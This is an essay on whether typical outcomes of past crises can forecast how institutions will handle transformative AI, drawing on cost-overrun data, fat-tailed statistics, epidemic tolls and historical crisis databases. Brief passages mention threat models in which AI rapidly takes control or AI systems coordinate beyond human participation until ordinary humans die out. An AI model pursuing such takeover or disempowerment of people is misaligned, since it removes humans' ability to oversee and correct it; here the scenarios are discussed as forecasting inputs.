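# Predicting how institutions will respond to transformative technology from typical past crises

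## The argument from typical past crises

Reference class forecasting predicts how a case will turn out from how similar cases turned out before. It grew out of research on why people underestimate how much their plans will cost and how long they will take. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since used it to predict how governments, regulators, firms and international bodies will respond to a transformative technology, meaning one that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. They suggest looking at how humanity has usually handled crises, taking the typical result as the forecast and giving little weight to the best and worst results. The approach is appealing because it draws on the long history of governments dealing with wars, epidemics and financial panics, when no government has yet dealt with a machine more capable than its own officials.

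### The outside view and its vocabulary

Someone who expects to finish a fifth of a project each day will predict that it takes five days. That prediction is an inside view because it comes from the details of the case and a model of how the work goes. *Inside outside view*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, contrasts it with the outside view, in which the forecaster ignores those details and predicts from a class of roughly similar past cases. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the distinction.

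Suppose the same person has records of seven earlier projects, which took 6, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 80 days. These projects are the reference class, the set of past cases similar enough to predict from. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred within the class. Three of the seven projects took more than ten days, so the base rate of that outcome is three in seven, or about 43 per cent. The median is ten days, since three projects took less time and three took more. From here on, "typical outcome" means the median. The mean, which is the total divided by the number of cases, is 20 days. The 80-day project makes the mean longer than any of the other six projects took. That project lies in the tail, the region of rare extreme outcomes at either end of a distribution. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when such extremes are large and common enough to dominate the mean.

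*When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, a guide from the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that many people use "base rate" interchangeably with "outside view" and "reference class". The difference matters because a forecaster can calculate a base rate correctly but from the wrong reference class.

In the example, there are good reasons to take the outside view. The person's estimate of five days is shorter than any project on the record took. It left out illness, interruptions and mistakes, which the old completion times already include, whether or not anyone could have listed them in advance. Experimental evidence also suggests that people neglect such records when they have a story. Collins, in *The outside view*, describes a study in which participants chose between a treatment and a control treatment that worked half the time. When the treatment had a 90 per cent success rate,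 participants chose it 90 per cent of the time if it came with a positive anecdote, but 39 per cent of the time if the anecdote was negative. When it had a 30 per cent success rate, they chose it 78 per cent of the time with a positive anecdote and 7 per cent with a negative one. Vivid accounts of AI ruin or AI paradise may sway readers in the same way.

Collins also gives the procedure that Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo set out in 2003. The planner identifies a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the present project at an appropriate point in that distribution. The last step is easy to skip, but the appropriate point is not always the middle. If the new project is three times the size of any on record, a sensible planner places it well towards the slow end.

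### The slow-takeoff post

The argument about AI appears in its simplest form in *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a short LessWrong post of 6 July 2022 that received one reply. Its pseudonymous author, Noosphere89 (2022), set out to draw lessons from the whole course of the COVID-19 pandemic, because earlier posts of this kind had been written in the middle of it.

In a slow takeoff, AI becomes very powerful over years, so institutions have time to react. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* contrasts this with a hard takeoff, in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly human level across the board, far surpasses that level in minutes, days or months. Noosphere89 leaves hard takeoff aside, and the argument requires this because the habits of legislatures would hardly matter if an AI system took control of everything within a week. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety,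 writes in its textbook that the key advantage of a slow takeoff is time to adapt and respond, so people who find a fault in their safety methods can correct it before the systems become much more powerful.

The argument is that AI belongs in a reference class with the other crises and existential risks humanity has faced, so a forecaster can set its particular features aside. Within that class, "The median outcome is usually what will happen." On this view, anyone predicting how a slow takeoff will go should therefore mostly ignore the best and worst scenarios.

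Taken literally, the premise about the median is false for many distributions. Only one of the seven projects above took the median time of ten days. The median is the middle case, and whether most cases fall near it depends on how tightly they cluster. A more charitable reading is that outcomes cluster enough that a forecast at the median is seldom far off. Six of the seven projects finished within five days of the median, but the other was seventy days off.

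Noosphere89 draws conclusions on five subjects from these premises and from the pandemic. On policy, Noosphere89 concludes that scenarios requiring great competence from civilisation deserve less weight, including both a purely positive outcome and a ban on AGI. Since AGI is so complicated, the argument goes, policy is useless for aligning it (making it act as people intend) unless governments become far more competent.

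Noosphere89 argues that effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where much of the early worry about AI developed, are almost certainly too worried about extinction, especially those whose main concern is suffering on a vast scale. The post attributes this error to selection, because people who go into alignment research tend to already believe in extreme worst cases. Noosphere89 also considers the average person building AI capabilities far too optimistic.

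Once people have built AGI, they will also have to live with it permanently, even after millions of deaths, much as they had to live with the coronavirus once it could no longer be eradicated. Noosphere89 thinks the conclusion is stronger for AI, because AI has benefits while the virus was almost purely a threat.

Because perfect control is impossible, partial and improvised fixes are necessary. Noosphere89 accuses alignment researchers of a "Nirvana Fallacy", holding out for a perfect solution when a good enough one would probably do. The example is an early proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, to align an AI with the "coherent extrapolated volition" of all humanity, however powerful the AI became and however long it ran. Noosphere89 also predicts that once AI affects real politics, the subject will become partisan and attract a flood of misinformation,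 and advises readers to be prepared to disregard any politicised parts of an expert consensus.

These conclusions rest on very different kinds of support. The low weight on bans and on extinction comes from the median. The forecasts about permanence and misinformation come from the pandemic alone, and one case can't show how outcomes are distributed. The advice about partial fixes rests on a judgement of how alignment researchers think. Noosphere89 names a reference class but never lists its members or shows how their outcomes were spread, which was the second step in Lovallo and Kahneman's procedure. The verdict on policy depends on AGI being complicated. That is a detail of the case, so it belongs to the inside view, which the post mostly sets aside.

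The pessimism about policy also fits poorly with the optimism about survival. If governments perform at their usual level, and that level does nothing to align AGI, then they leave the danger unchanged. The optimism must therefore rest on something else, perhaps that the improvised technical fixes will be enough or that AI will do about as much damage as earlier crises did. The post gives little argument for either.

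### A reply with two distributions

The only commenter on *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* asked what happens to the argument if humanity dies in the median outcome as well as the worst one, and sketched two possible worlds. In the first, called the balanced world here, most of the probability is on middling outcomes, some good and some bad. In the second, the lethal world, nearly all of it is on extinction. The table lists the outcomes from best to worst, with a running total of their probabilities.

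| Outcome, best to worst | Balanced world | Running total | Lethal world | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment fully solved, utopia | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Good world with partly aligned AGI | 48% | 49% | – | 1% |
| Agreement never to develop AGI | 1% | 50% | 1% | 2% |
| Bad world with partly unaligned AGI, or permanent dystopia | 49% | 99% | 1% | 3% |
| Extinction, or worse | 1% | 100% | 97% | 100% |

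The median is the outcome at which the cumulative probability reaches half. In the lethal world, extinction has a probability of 97 per cent, so it is the median outcome. A forecaster who follows the rule and ignores the worst outcome there also ignores the typical one.

The top three rows of the balanced world add up to exactly 50 per cent, so the median falls on the line between a world that never develops AGI and a bad world with partly unaligned AGI. Shifting one percentage point from the good world to the bad one would make the bad world the median, while shifting two points from the bad world to the good one would make the good world the median. So even where the probabilities suit the method best, "the typical outcome" does not settle whether things go well.

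A further change to the balanced world, which the commenter did not make, shows a more general weakness of the median. Suppose the last two figures are exchanged, so that the bad world has a probability of 1 per cent and extinction 49 per cent. The median stays the same, because it depends on how much probability lies on each side of the middle, not on how terrible the lower half is. Yet a person choosing how much to spend on prevention would care about that exchange more than about anything else in the table.

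Both worlds are also compatible with the same history. Humanity survived every crisis in the reference class, since otherwise no one would be alive to compile it, so the median past outcome is survival in both worlds. Using that median to predict the median outcome of a future crisis is sound only if the new crisis is like a random draw from the class. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on Noosphere89's opening premise, that AI belongs with past crises, which is also the premise with the least support.

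A little arithmetic shows what happens to a forecaster who is unsure of it. Let *p* be the probability that AI belongs with past crises, take the base rate of extinction among them at face value as zero, and suppose that otherwise the lethal world is the real one. The probability of extinction is then

(*p* × 0) + ((1 − *p*) × 0.97).

With *p* at 80 per cent, the chance of extinction is about 19 per cent. The median outcome remains survival until *p* falls to about 48 per cent. Above that level, growing doubt about the class raises the chance of extinction without changing the forecast of someone who looks only at the median.

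None of this makes the lethal world likely. The commenter thought the real world was much closer to it than to the balanced one, but gave no evidence, and a defender of the outside view could fairly call the 97 per cent the kind of inside-view figure that base rates are meant to correct. The lethal world's distribution of outcomes is also open to dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues against what it describes as a common view among people who expect superintelligent AI, that outcomes are all or nothing and depend on alignment alone. It argues that such AI would bring a wide range of other developments to prepare for. The more room there is for intermediate outcomes, the less reason there is to put nearly everything in the bottom row.

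There are reasons to doubt, however, that AI is a random draw from the class of past crises, and Noosphere89, who wrote the post, gave one in a later note. Noosphere89 argued that a very good future probably requires alignment, even though modern capitalism works tolerably well without people being aligned with one another. Self-interest is enough now because people's labour is valuable to others. With advanced AI, human labour might have no economic value, or even negative value if adding a person to an AI company made the company worse. If so, a condition that held through earlier crises would no longer hold.

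The commenter also raised the separate question of what people should aim for. Noosphere89 was writing about prediction, and an unlikely outcome can still be worth working towards. The commenter suggested aiming at least for the median among the outcomes in which humanity survives. In the lethal world there are three of these, each with a 1 per cent chance, and the middle one is an agreement never to develop AGI, which is one of the outcomes Noosphere89 had told readers to discount.

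### Response and damage

In the post, "outcome" covers both the institutional response, which is what governments, regulators, firms and international bodies do about a threat, and the damage the threat does to people. "How will it go?" is therefore three questions: whether institutions act at all, how well they act, and how much damage results. Past cases are better evidence on some of these questions than on others.

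A base rate is well suited to predicting whether institutions will act, because the answer is close to yes or no, provided that the forecaster defines "acting" in advance. How well they will act is harder to score, but this is where the median past response is most useful. The same kinds of ministries and companies respond to one crisis after another, with the same budget cycles and rivalries, so it is reasonable to expect their next performance to resemble the usual one.

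Damage depends on the threat as well as the response, and the threat can change while institutions stay the same. A fire brigade of average skill will save most of a house from a kitchen fire but may save very little of a burning chemical plant. Damage also tends to be concentrated in the worst cases. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?*, a statistical analysis of deaths in war, attributes 98.8 per cent of annual conflict deaths, measured as a share of world population, to cases in which that share reached at least 0.01 per cent. Someone who knew only the median conflict would therefore know almost nothing about how many people conflicts kill. The same analysis puts the median annual probability of extinction through conflict at zero across its best-fitting distributions, so the concentration of deaths in the worst cases does not by itself show that a conflict could kill everyone.

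Sorted this way, Noosphere89's doubt about a ban concerns whether institutions will act, the low opinion of AI policy concerns how well they will act, and the reassurance about extinction concerns damage. Inferring middling damage from a middling response assumes that mediocre handling of AI will do about as much harm as mediocre handling of earlier threats did. Raemon (2025) rejects this assumption in *Nice-ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*. Even in a generous scenario, where the transition to an AI economy is smooth, the Earth becomes a protected zone, and something like property rights survives, Raemon expects ordinary humans and most of their interests to die out within a few decades. The AI systems in this scenario coordinate in ways that ordinary humans are too slow to take part in. Raemon offers this as a moderately confident guess. If it is even roughly right,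 the damage could be total even if institutions do better than their historical average.

Conversely, a clumsy response can look adequate if the threat is mild. A forecaster who judges institutions by how little harm followed will then credit them with competence they never had to show.

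## Cost forecasts for large projects, where the method has been tested

The outside view has had its fairest test in large construction projects. Planners forecast what a railway will cost, and years later anyone with the accounts can compare the forecast with the actual cost. Researchers have collected thousands of these comparisons, so they have a list of past cases with a measured outcome for each, which the slow-takeoff post lacked.

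The method goes back to Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 work on the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a plan's costs, time and risks and overestimate its benefits. They traced the error to the inside view and proposed a remedy. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) quotes their advice that forecasters should use all the "distributional information" available, meaning the spread of past results as well as their average.

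Their evidence came from a limited set of laboratory experiments, as Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference class forecasting*, a review of 61 articles. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg applied the idea to large datasets on real projects. He added that overruns also occur because promoters sometimes understate costs on purpose, since an honest figure would lose them the funding.

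Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about whether the remedy would work when costs were deliberately understated. According to *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), Flyvbjerg saw little potential for it where politics was the main cause. Kahneman expected it to work anyway, provided that an independent agency did the checking, because it bases the estimate on past results rather than the promoter's judgement. If Kahneman was right, a forecaster can correct the next estimate without knowing why past ones were too low, as long as the same causes keep operating as they did before.

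### The procedure, with real figures

For construction costs, the distribution in Kahneman and Lovallo's procedure consists of cost overruns. The planner compares each completed project's final cost with its estimate and ranks the overruns. After placing the new project among them, the planner raises its estimate by a percentage, called an uplift, that depends on how much risk of overspending the funder will accept. The uplift is the median overrun if the funder accepts an even chance of overspending, or the overrun that 80 per cent of past projects did not exceed if the funder wants to be 80 per cent sure of staying within budget.

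Optimism can return when the planner judges how the project compares with others in its class. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that this can happen whenever someone calls a project safer than its class without objective evidence. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version of the method in which the planner places the project by intuition and then corrects that placement, because the first guess will probably be too optimistic.

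According to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013), the method moves the best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range around that guess to match the range of the class.

British transport planners have to follow a procedure of this kind. The official guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, requires an outside view, and *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* supplies figures. The consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared that update for the Department for Transport in 2020, using records that include Flyvbjerg's database, so it is not an independent check on the method. Its rail class has 355 projects. If engineers estimate that a new line will cost £1 billion before any allowance for risk, the budget depends on the stage of planning and on how sure the funder wants to be of staying within it.

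| Stage of planning | Uplift for even odds | Budget | Uplift for 80% certainty | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic outline (earliest) | 19% | £1.19bn | 121% | £2.21bn |
| Outline | 19% | £1.19bn | 77% | £1.77bn |
| Full business case | 19% | £1.19bn | 60% | £1.60bn |

The median overrun is the same at every stage, which surprised the consultants. They attribute this to major changes of scope, which affect only a minority of projects and become less likely as planning proceeds. Years of design work halved the uplift needed for 80 per cent certainty, an improvement that the median does not show.

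The median cost overrun among 5,303 computer projects was zero, so a planner who budgeted for the typical outcome would set nothing aside for overruns. But the mean overrun was 42 per cent, even after the consultants had dropped the most extreme 5 per cent of results at each end.

The figures also depend on the reference class. The 18 British rail projects alone have a median overrun of 12 per cent, although the consultants consider fewer than 20 projects too few to use. *Survival of the Unfittest*, drawing on earlier data, put the uplift for even odds at 40 per cent. The same railway could therefore get an uplift of 12, 19 or 40 per cent. Planners can at least test which projects to group together. The consultants found no significant difference between overruns on bridges and on tunnels, so they pooled them. British roads differed from foreign ones on several tests, so the consultants recommended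 a British class for road costs.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Britain made the method compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park studied 39 large British transport projects that were approved after that and finished before 2019. Their costs exceeded their budgets by 5 per cent on average, whereas an earlier review for the Treasury had found an average overrun of 38 per cent across 50 large public projects. The planners had aimed for a 50 per cent chance of staying within budget, and 62 per cent of the projects did so. Park also examined 68 American projects whose planners used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model of the project many times with random inputs. Those planners had aimed for a 70 per cent chance of staying within budget, but only 53 per cent of the projects did so.

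Part of the fall from 38 to 5 per cent comes from the larger budgets that reference class forecasting produces, because Park measured overruns against budgets that included contingency funds. A railway that costs £1.3 billion is 30 per cent over a budget of £1 billion but only 9 per cent over one of £1.19 billion, though the public pays the same amount in both cases. The Treasury's 50 projects were also a broader mix than Park's, and Park's data leave out cancelled projects, including many of the worst. Managers may also spend a larger contingency simply because they have it.

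The share of projects within budget is better evidence because it measures what the planners promised. With only 39 projects, a result 12 points above the target could easily be chance, so the British figures are consistent with forecasts that were about right. The American shortfall is too large to dismiss as chance. Extreme results still occurred in Britain, where the median project came in about 5 per cent under budget but the worst went 176 per cent over.

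Other tests have mostly favoured the method, with some conditions. *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management* (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016) found that it beat both Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which projects the final cost from progress and spending so far. Cantarelli and colleagues note that this comparison used a single construction project, and that the method did better only when the reference class closely resembled the project. They also describe a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, in which the method gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but other statistical methods did better once detailed estimates existed. A study of Icelandic roads found no urgent need for the method because forecasts were already good.

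However, *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* documents the method's inaccuracy in one such project, the Signalling Programme. According to research that Cantarelli and colleagues review, applying the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones. Anyone who discounts exceptional successes because most cases are mediocre also risks rejecting good projects.

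Some critics reject the psychology behind the method. Love and colleagues, whose work the review also covers, attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting, and point out that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. This disagreement affects the explanation more than the forecast, because the record of past overruns already includes the effects of complexity. But when conditions change, a planner needs to know what caused the past overruns to judge whether the cause is still there.

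Planners can make the reference class more relevant by requiring past projects to share more features with the new one, but each added requirement leaves fewer projects to compare. Railway planners have enough past projects to exclude some and still make a forecast. Someone forecasting the response to a new technology starts with only a handful of dissimilar crises, and excluding any would leave too few.

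### The Olympic Games and the power law

Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Lunn (2020), in *Regression to the Tail*, studied the Olympics, a class with much more extreme overruns. They found reliable data on overruns for 19 of the 30 Summer and Winter Games held between 1960 and 2016, and all 19 went over budget. The average overrun was 172 per cent after inflation, at which a budget of $1 billion would become $2.72 billion. The median was 118 per cent. Beijing in 2008 reported an overrun of 2 per cent, while Montreal in 1976 reached 720 per cent. Their averages for other projects were 20 per cent for roads, 45 for rail and 90 for large dams.

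When they fitted standard distributions to these overruns, only fat-tailed ones worked. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, fitted well. So did a power law, which has the form

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x of at least m.

Here m is the smallest possible value, and the exponent a determines how quickly large values become rare. A smaller exponent means a fatter tail. Suppose that a is 1.1 and that X is the loss from a crisis. To find the median, set the probability to one half:

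(m/x)^1.1 = 1/2, so x = 2^(1/1.1) × m, or about 1.9m.

The mean equals m plus the area under the probability curve beyond m. That area is m/(a − 1), so the mean is am/(a − 1), or 11m. The chance that a crisis exceeds the mean is (1/11)^1.1, or about 7 per cent, and the crises that do account for about 79 per cent of all the damage.

A small change in the exponent a greatly changes the mean but barely changes the median. If a falls from 1.1 to 1, the median rises from 1.9m to 2m, but the mean becomes infinite. In practice, the average of the recorded cases then never settles and tends to keep climbing as bigger cases arrive. When a is above 1 but no more than 2, the mean is finite but the variance, the usual measure of spread, is infinite, and the recorded average approaches the true one very slowly. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo, 2020) gives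 an example with an exponent of about 1.13, where it would take 10^14 observations to make the average as reliable as the average of 30 observations from a bell curve.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues say in their abstract that Olympic costs have infinite mean and variance. But their fitted exponents for overruns lie between 1.2 and 1.7, which implies infinite variance and a finite mean, as they acknowledge later in the article. The evidence for a power law is also weaker than the abstract suggests, because nineteen Games were too few for their tests to establish that it fitted better than a lognormal. The long-run average overrun is 169 per cent under the lognormal and 746 per cent under one of their power laws.

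They call the pattern "regression to the tail", meaning that an overrun larger than any so far will eventually occur. The phrase plays on Francis Galton's regression to the mean, the tendency of very tall parents to have children closer to average height. In *The law of regression to the tail*, Flyvbjerg (2020) extends the idea to pandemics and the climate, and expects a pandemic worse than COVID-19 and a climate more extreme than any people have seen.

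Part of this is true of any quantity with no upper limit. If cases are independent and come from the same distribution, the next one has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding all of the previous 19, whether the tail is fat or thin. The tail does affect how far new records exceed old ones. In a power law with an exponent of 1.1, half of all new records are at least 1.9 times the old record, however high it was. In a thin-tailed distribution, new records tend to exceed old ones by less and less. The climate fits this account less well than pandemics do, because warming shifts the whole distribution and would produce new records even if the tail were thin.

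### A good guess and a bad plan

The median is the single guess with the lowest expected penalty if the penalty is proportional to the size of the miss and is the same for guessing too high as for guessing too low.

Preparation has a different penalty, since having too little protection usually costs far more than having too much. Suppose that each unit of protection costs £1, whether or not it is needed, and each unit of unprotected loss costs £10. Another unit of protection is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it is above one in ten. With an exponent of 1.1, the chance falls to one in ten at a loss of about 8m, so the right amount of protection is about 8m. If each unit of unprotected loss costs £100, the right amount is about 66m. Preparing for the median loss, 1.9m, is right only when a unit of unprotected loss costs exactly twice as much as a unit of protection.

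Cost planners reason in much the same way when they choose the 80 per cent uplift over the 50 per cent one. Even the higher uplift does not show how bad the remaining fifth of cases will be. Taleb and colleagues point out that insurers instead use expected shortfall, which depends on the average loss beyond a chosen threshold. In the same power law, 80 per cent of losses are below 4.3m, but the rest average about 48m. They add that the Netherlands builds its dykes for extreme sea levels, including levels higher than any on record.

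### Deaths in epidemics and wars

Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, applied this kind of analysis to 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000, and the mean was about 64 times as high, at 4.9 million. They estimated the tail from the 25 or so epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Their result corresponds to a tail exponent of about 0.6, which is low enough to imply an infinite mean. They report that they had earlier found similarly erratic behaviour in war casualties.

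An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, and Cirillo and Taleb's method allows for this limit. They stretch the scale so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, lies at infinity, fit the curve on that scale and then convert back. The estimated mean is 7 million deaths, which is finite but higher than the simple average. The limit has little effect on the rest of the curve because the deadliest epidemic on record, the Black Death, killed around 140 million people, a small fraction of 7.7 billion.

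Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and raised a more serious objection, that they are compatible with a power law but do not establish one. A lognormal curve fitted all 72 epidemics, while a power law fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. Random samples from the lognormal looked just like the historical record. The record also has many gaps, with only one epidemic, the Black Death, between 735 and 1485, but about one every two years after 2000.

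Corral reserves the term "fat-tailed" for distributions that eventually behave like power laws, which excludes the lognormal. The lognormal is still fat-tailed in the broader sense that its extremes dominate the mean. Corral's fitted values imply a median of about 71,000 deaths and, if the curve stops at 7.7 billion deaths, a mean of about 11 million, roughly 160 times the median. The dispute matters a great deal for estimating the chance of a pandemic that kills a billion people, but whichever side is right, the typical epidemic is a poor guide to how much harm epidemics do.

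### Whether responses have fat tails too

Overruns and deaths are both losses. Institutional responses might vary much less, in which case the median would be a safer guide to them. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, explains how a thin-tailed cause can have a fat-tailed effect. Pandemic deaths follow a power law, he argues, but the growth rate behind them does not. Suppose that the number of deaths is X = e^r, where r is the total growth over some period, and that the chance of r exceeding any value s is e^(−as), which is a thin-tailed distribution. Deaths exceed x exactly when r exceeds the natural logarithm of x, so

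P(X > x) = P(r > ln x) = e^(−a ln x) = x^(−a).

This is a power law with m equal to 1. Much of a government's response to an epidemic affects the growth rate. Suppose one government holds weekly growth in infections to 10 per cent and another holds it to 20. After 30 weeks, infections have multiplied by 17 in the first country and by 237 in the second. Someone grading the two responses might rate them as similar, although the second country has about 14 times as many infections.

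Some questions about responses cannot have fat tails. A forecast of the probability that a parliament will pass a law within two years can be wrong only by a limited amount, because a probability lies between 0 and 1. Taleb and colleagues make this point about yes-or-no forecasts in general, but warn that the consequences of the event have no such limit. They also note that a forecast can change what people do. If a warning leads a government to act and the disaster never comes, that does not show the warning was wrong.

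Cost overruns are losses, but governments, committees and contractors produced them, which is a reason to doubt that responses always stay within narrow limits. In a table compiled by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, overruns on computer procurement have a fatter tail (exponent 0.9) than deaths in terrorist attacks (1.4). They attribute the tail of Olympic cost overruns to how the Games work. A host can hardly ever withdraw, cannot move the opening date and must pay for any overrun. The parts of the project depend closely on one another, planning takes seven years or more, and almost every host is a beginner. Flyvbjerg and colleagues admit that such explanations are partly speculative.

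If they are right, responses should vary modestly where officials can postpone a decision, trade one aim against another or abandon a failing plan, and far more widely where they can't. Emergencies often resemble the Olympics in this way. A government cannot refuse or postpone a pandemic, and most of the ministers in charge have never handled one. None of these studies measures responses separately from the money or lives lost, so we can only guess how widely responses vary. To find out, researchers would need a list of past crises that records both what the authorities did and how much people suffered.

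## Historical societies in crisis and how their crises ended

CrisisDB is an attempt at something close to that list. The historian Daniel Hoyer built it with Peter Turchin, a biologist who turned to history, and many colleagues at Seshat, a databank on past societies. In *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way*, Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) coded 168 crises, from prehistoric societies to industrial states, on a single scheme that covers both the harm people suffered and the reforms that followed. Earlier writers had generalised from a few famous collapses, above all Rome's.

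### What counts as a crisis

*What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* (FJehn, 2024) describes how a research team consulted historians, searched the literature, collected 250 cases of societies in crisis and kept the 168 with enough data. These cases include the French Revolution, the break-up of the Mughal Empire and Japan's Meiji Restoration. The team defines a crisis as "a period of high societal stress and risk of systemic dysfunction", in which unrest or institutional failure appears to have risen compared with the previous fifty years or so. A crisis in this sense need not end in disaster. The median crisis lasted 22 years, but some ended within a year and others lasted more than two centuries.

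The public version of the data, Seshat's *Crisis Consequences*, has fifteen entries for harm in each crisis, including population decline, epidemic, uprising, revolution, civil war, conquest, assassination and collapse. Six more entries cover reforms to constitutions, labour, unfree labour, voting rights, public goods and religion. The team adds up the harms to give each crisis a severity score out of fifteen.

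### How often each harm occurred

Turchin's popular book *End Times* (2023) gives percentages for several of these harms. They probably come from an earlier, smaller sample, since The Conclave's *How to avoid a civil war by the man who predicted Trump* mentions 100 crises and the public data still mark which cases were in the first hundred. The table combines the book's figures, as Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025) reports them, with two that FJehn gives for the full sample.

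| Consequence | Share of crises | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Revolution, civil war or both | 75% | Earlier |
| Many elites lose their rank | Nearly two thirds | Earlier |
| End of the state, by conquest or break-up | 60% | Earlier |
| Population decline | 50% | Earlier |
| Assassination | 40% | Earlier |
| Major epidemic | 30% | Earlier |
| Attempt to exterminate elites | About 17% | Earlier |
| Civil war | About 50% | 168 cases |
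| Collapse | About 5% | 168 cases |

When a neighbour conquers a state, that state has ended, although its people may go on farming and paying taxes to new rulers. Collapse is much more drastic and is a separate category in the data. The share of crises that destroyed a society could therefore be 60 per cent or 5 per cent, depending on what "destroyed" means.

According to Hoyer, Francois and colleagues (2026), in *Flattening the curve on societal crisis*, the "vast majority" of crises ended in massive loss of life, the failure of critical institutions, civil war or complete collapse. A crisis counts toward that majority if it had any one of these outcomes, so each outcome could be much less common than the total suggests. For example, if each occurred in half of all crises, independently of the others, only one crisis in sixteen would avoid all four.

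The team found that the outcomes were uncorrelated and roughly independent, and the 2025 study concludes that there is no "typical" societal crisis. Each of the three most common harms in the table occurred in more than half of crises, but if they are independent, all three occurred together in only 30 per cent (2/3 × 3/4 × 3/5). A forecaster who predicts each harm separately and then combines the predictions will therefore describe a set of harms that most societies in crisis did not experience.

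The severity scores cluster around a middle value, and FJehn compares their distribution to a bell curve. But adding up many unrelated yes-or-no items tends to produce this shape whatever the items are. Two crises with the same score may have no harm in common. The score also gives an epidemic one point whether it killed a thousand people or a third of the population, so it does not reflect the fat tails that Cirillo and Taleb found in epidemic deaths.

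### Egypt after the plague

Fourteenth-century Egypt suffered several of the common harms at once. Inequality had been growing when floods ruined the food supply and plague, which arrived in 1347, killed a large part of the population. The Mamluks, the military caste that ruled the country, responded by tightening their control. According to Hoyer and colleagues, the Mamluks diverted much money and labour to monuments to their own power when the population needed relief. Sultan Hasan began his enormous mosque in Cairo in 1356, and a rival killed him in 1361.

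Civil war broke out and, according to the same account, the Mamluk empire collapsed "not long after" the sultan's assassination. The phrase is loose, since a new line of Mamluk sultans took power in 1382 and held Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517. Whether the case counts as the end of a state depends on how many years after a crisis the coder includes.

The same plague struck England and was no milder there, but FJehn notes that it led to some redistribution of wealth and stronger rights for workers. The two countries' elites made different choices about who should bear the burden, which is some evidence that responses vary widely even when the threat is the same.

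Other crises went much worse than Egypt's. During the French Wars of Religion in the late sixteenth century, civil war, massacres, famine and disease killed more than 3 million people. An assassin killed King Henry III, ending the Valois dynasty.

### Reform in England

A few societies came through their crises with little damage. *Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four of them: Rome from 494 to 287 BC, England from 1819 to 1838, Russia from 1855 to 1881 and the United States from 1914 to 1939. It uses structural-demographic theory, devised by the sociologist Jack Goldstone in the 1980s, which identifies three pressures that build up before a crisis: most people's living standards fall, more people compete for elite positions than there are positions, and the state runs short of money.

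In England, labourers' wages had been falling since 1750, and the industrial cities were crowded and unhealthy. University enrolments had climbed steeply, which the study treats as a sign of too many would-be elites. In 1819 a huge crowd gathered at Peterloo, in Manchester, to demand votes for all men and better working conditions, and the authorities broke it up by force, killing several people. Parliament extended the vote to smaller landowners and some townspeople in 1832, abolished slavery in the empire in 1833 and rewrote the Poor Law in 1834. Further protests led in 1838 to the People's Charter, a list of demands for political reform. Strikes spread across the country's factories in 1842, and riots broke out in 1848. Parliament kept passing reforms into the 1860s, extending the vote again in 1867, and England had no revolution.

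*Crises Averted* gives much of the credit to a large group of politicians who were willing to give up some privileges, and to a state with enough revenue to pay for reform. It also considers a less flattering explanation, that millions of discontented people emigrated. But it notes that Ireland lost a larger share of its people this way and had more political violence, and that France and Spain also had colonies and still had revolutions.

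However, the study portrays Parliament too favorably. It presents the 1834 Poor Law as an attempt to increase support for people who could not work, but one of the law's main aims was to cut the cost of relief, and it pushed many poor people into workhouses. The study also states that the 1867 reform gave all men the vote, which they did not get until 1918. Parliament rejected the Charter three times. Wages rose during these years and the authorities arrested many Chartists, so reform may deserve less credit for ending the crisis than the study gives it.

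In two of the other cases, reforms seem to have postponed the crisis rather than ended it. Alexander II of Russia freed the serfs but made them compensate their former owners. Assassins killed him in 1881, and revolution ended the dynasty in 1917. *Crises Averted* concedes that Russia may only have delayed its crisis. In Rome, patricians cancelled debts, redistributed land and gave ordinary citizens their own officials, the tribunes. The same grievances returned, and in 133 BC a group of senators murdered a tribune, Tiberius Gracchus, which began a century of intermittent civil war.

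The United States has the best claim to lasting success. In the early 1900s the federal government began to mediate strikes and tax incomes, and a 1908 law let injured railway workers seek compensation from their employers. In the 1930s Congress added unemployment insurance, old-age pensions and a right to bargain collectively. Unrest stayed low for decades. But all four societies had recently conquered territory, which gave them resources for reform that a country without conquests would lack. The study also does not test its explanation against a matching set of societies that tried reform and failed. It mentions two, Bourbon France and Qing China, and suggests that their reforms were too narrow.

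### The same rule with a grimmer class

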